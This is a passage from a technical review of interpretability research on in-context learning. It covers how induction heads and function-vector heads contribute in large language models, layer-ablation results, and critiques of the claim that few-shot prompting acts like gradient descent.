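The framework also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures without biasing the score. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 1% of the intended tests, but a researcher uses it in half of the tests run because it often fails. Each result from that swap gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other result gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average still estimates the score on the original mixture. In Asiaee's experiments, this method was better for finding failures than for confirming high scores, which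 sometimes took about twice as many tests.

A precise score can still depend heavily on the kind of test. Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The best simplified version agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

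A narrow margin of error doesn't distinguish between explanations either. Asiaee tested five circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 heads, by copying their activations from a normal run into a corrupted one. All five restored about 96–97% of the model's preference for the correct name, and each needed fewer than 120 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90%. Asiaee presents the framework as a way to estimate a score, not to identify the right causal structure.

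## Do the same stages appear in large language models?

The question combines three claims. The first is that components from the small networks, such as the previous-token head, also occur in large models. The second is that the stages occur in the same order, with early layers gathering nearby tokens and later layers using them. The third and strongest is that language models fit a predictor to the examples in a prompt by something like gradient descent. A model could have induction heads without fitting a predictor, so evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others.

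### Induction heads beyond two layers

Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve sharply as induction heads formed, between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

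They also changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous position's key. This change does part of the token binding without a previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. One-layer models with this change learned from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. This is good evidence that binding limits when the ability appears, though other mechanisms may also contribute in large models.

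The most direct evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, because the cost rises faster than the size of the model. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
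| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the larger models, "induction head" is also a looser term, because Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by how they behave on a repeated sequence of random tokens, not by tracing the circuit. Unless such a head relies on position alone, an earlier layer must have supplied information about neighbouring tokens, but the behaviour doesn't show that a previous-token head supplied it.

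Some of these heads do more than copy. In a 40-layer model with about 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also worked across translations, attending to the word in the other language whose translation should come next. Another, given lines that followed a few made-up patterns, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern as the current line. These are hand-picked cases, so they show what induction heads can do but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

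### Heads that carry the task

Later studies removed heads from larger models and measured few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, much like the task vector in the Markov-chain networks. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered.

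Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy somewhat, but many of them score fairly high as function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt removed only induction heads that were not in the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads.

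The few-shot test somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks to select and test the heads reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. I would therefore put more weight on the weak effect of pure induction heads than on the strong effect of function-vector heads.

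Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from how in-context learning is measured. When it was measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly as size increased. That difference can also grow when ablation makes predictions worse. If removing a head raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.9 at the 500th, predictions are worse at both positions, yet the measured in-context learning rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw such increases when they removed most other heads.

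In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) found a larger effect from removing induction heads. In models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters that they trained on ordinary text, removing the top 2% in each layer lowered scores on simple few-shot tasks by 14.6% to 22.6%. Removing random heads changed the scores by −4.2% to +17.0%, so the measurements are noisy. They did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so heads that do both jobs may account for some of the drop.

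Their main experiment added short copying exercises to the training text. In the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot scores did not consistently improve. At all three sizes, removing the top induction heads harmed these models less than it harmed models trained only on ordinary text. A clear induction pattern is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on the heads that show it.

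Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. One could test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

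### Deleting and swapping layers

Swapping the layers of a two-layer network would break its induction circuit, because the second layer's matching depends on what the first layer copies. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, then compared the predictions with the original ones. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. The main exception was the first layer, where either change severely damaged the predictions. Middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping two did less harm than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found, by deleting layers, that only the first was crucial.

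This is weaker evidence against a fixed order than it seems. If a model binds tokens into pairs in layer 3 and uses the pairs in layer 8, swapping layers 5 and 6 does not change which step comes first. The scores are also averages over ordinary text, so if only 5% of predictions depended on an induction circuit, destroying it completely would change at most 5% of predictions.

The first layer could be important even if it doesn't bind tokens. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the step that converts tokens into vectors. Deleting this layer gives every later layer inputs unlike those it was trained on.

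From these results and others, they propose that language models work in four stages:

1. Early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The layers up to about the middle build features that could be useful for prediction.
3. Later layers turn the features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers remove what is no longer needed and adjust the final probabilities.

The evidence is mostly correlational. Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do. When the researchers applied the model's final readout after each layer, they found little progress towards the eventual prediction in the first half of the layers. Around the midpoint, neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and in the last layers neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them.

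The first of these steps resembles token binding, since both copy earlier tokens forward. But joining "New" to "York" makes one item out of two, whereas binding 8 to 4 stores an example of a rule. The later steps don't require the model to fit a rule or look one up, so the scheme would also suit a model that never learned from its context. Its stages are ranges of layers rather than specific quantities that known parts of the model use. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may be processed differently.

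### Continuing a translation before starting it

Daniels and colleagues tested whether a language model shows the split they had found between the first prediction after a label and the later ones. They gave training checkpoints of OLMo, an openly released model, translation tasks defined by examples in the prompt. The model learned to continue a translation before it learned to start one. For example, if the answer were "guten Morgen" and each word were one token, a checkpoint between these two stages could supply "Morgen" after "guten" but could not yet produce "guten".

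This matches the order in the synthetic task. One possible explanation is that the model has to identify the task from the examples to produce the first word, but can rely on the first word to produce the second. Another is that "Morgen" often follows "guten" in German text, so a model can get the second word right without translating. Such familiarity couldn't have helped the network in the synthetic task, because the test systems were new to it. The OLMo result also shows only the order in which abilities appear during training, not which layers perform them or in what order.

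### Is few-shot learning gradient descent?

In 2023, Dai and colleagues argued that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. They proposed that the examples change the model's activations as gradient descent on its weights would. Von Oswald and colleagues' constructions require much less, because their forward pass optimises only a small predictor. The two claims are easy to confuse because both processes are called "gradient descent".

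Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence for the stronger claim. They compared the changes that examples in the prompt made to attention outputs with the changes that fine-tuning made, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Untrained networks scored about as well as trained ones (0.09 against 0.05 on one sentiment dataset), even though an untrained network can't learn from a prompt. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model did better on some datasets but not on others. They also showed that the original way of normalising the vectors could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

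They also point to a structural problem. Fine-tuning updates an early layer using gradients that have passed back through all the later layers, but in a forward pass an early layer receives nothing from later ones. When they updated each layer using only its own prediction error, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. The objection doesn't apply to the synthetic constructions in the same way, because the small predictor there usually needs no gradient from later layers.

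Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenged both claims. Their most important point is that language models learn from ordinary text, while the synthetic networks learned from sequences made of regression problems. It isn't surprising that those networks learned regression, and the existence proofs don't cover training on ordinary text.

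They also argue from the weights of LLaMA-7B, an open language model. Von Oswald and colleagues' one-step construction would require its key and query matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices are far less sparse. This argument is less convincing, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream can fill in the zeros without changing what the attention layer computes.

Gradient descent on a batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas language models are sensitive to order. This rules out exact batch gradient descent, but stacked gradient steps also depend on order under a causal mask. Suppose the examples are 1→1 and 1→3, the query is 1, and each of two layers takes a step of size 0.25. The first layer predicts 1 for the query. The second layer uses the errors left at the earlier positions, and the first of those positions had access only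 to its own example. The final prediction is about 1.69, or about 1.56 with the examples reversed. Ordinary gradient descent would give 1.5 in either order.

Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which can depend on order, and found that LLaMA's in-context predictions were considerably more sensitive to order than either. But that comparison doesn't test a small predictor inside the forward pass.

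Finally, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they had put in its prompts. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the fine-tuned and prompted models than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. The same was true when they updated only one layer's value matrices, their best guess at where a small predictor might be. They could not try every subset of the weights, and they acknowledge that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a hypothesis. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning, but do not settle whether some language models fit a small predictor on some prompts.

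Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) tested a different analogy in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They showed each model several of its own earlier answers, each with a score, and asked for a better one. They proved that linear attention can add up the answers, weighted by their scores. With centred scores and a simplified output layer, this is the same as an update by REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an output more likely the more reward it receives.

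In five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, higher-scoring answers gained more probability, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.74. Shuffling the scores brought the correlations close to zero, which shows that the models use the scores, but not that they use them through this algorithm. Any model that has learned to prefer highly rated examples would respond similarly. Kaneko and Baldwin don't claim that trained models contain their construction. They also report that prompting and REINFORCE fine-tuning shift the outputs in similar directions, but given Deutch and colleagues' result, that comparison should include an untrained model as a control.

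### Known rules and unknown ones

For ordinary text, researchers don't know the best possible prediction, so they can't compare a model with it. High few-shot accuracy is also ambiguous, because the examples may only help the model identify a task it has already learned. Shen and colleagues suspect this is what happens. Fine-tuning LLaMA on eight examples gave an accuracy of 0.42 on classifying news topics. It took 512 examples to reach 0.69, which prompting roughly matched with only a few. If LLaMA learned the topics during pretraining, it only has to recognise the task from the prompt, just as a network that has memorized its Markov chains only has to recognise the right one.

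Large models also have many heads that can replace one another. The largest Pythia model that Yin and Steinhardt studied has 1,024 heads, so removing the top 2% removes about 20 and may leave others that do the same job. Averaging accuracy over their 19 test tasks can also hide a head's effect. If a head were essential for one task and irrelevant to the rest, removing it would lower the average by about five percentage points at most.

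One way around these difficulties is to give a language model a prompt that follows a known rule, such as a Markov chain over invented words. In A B A C A B A, B follows A in two of three cases, so the counts give B a probability of 2/3 as the next word. If the model stores the previous word at each position, changing the one stored at C from A to B should remove C from the matches and raise the probability of B. What the model learned from ordinary text might keep its probabilities from matching the counts exactly, so the direction and relative size of the shift would be the better test. Even a clear success wouldn't show how often the model uses the same circuit on ordinary text.
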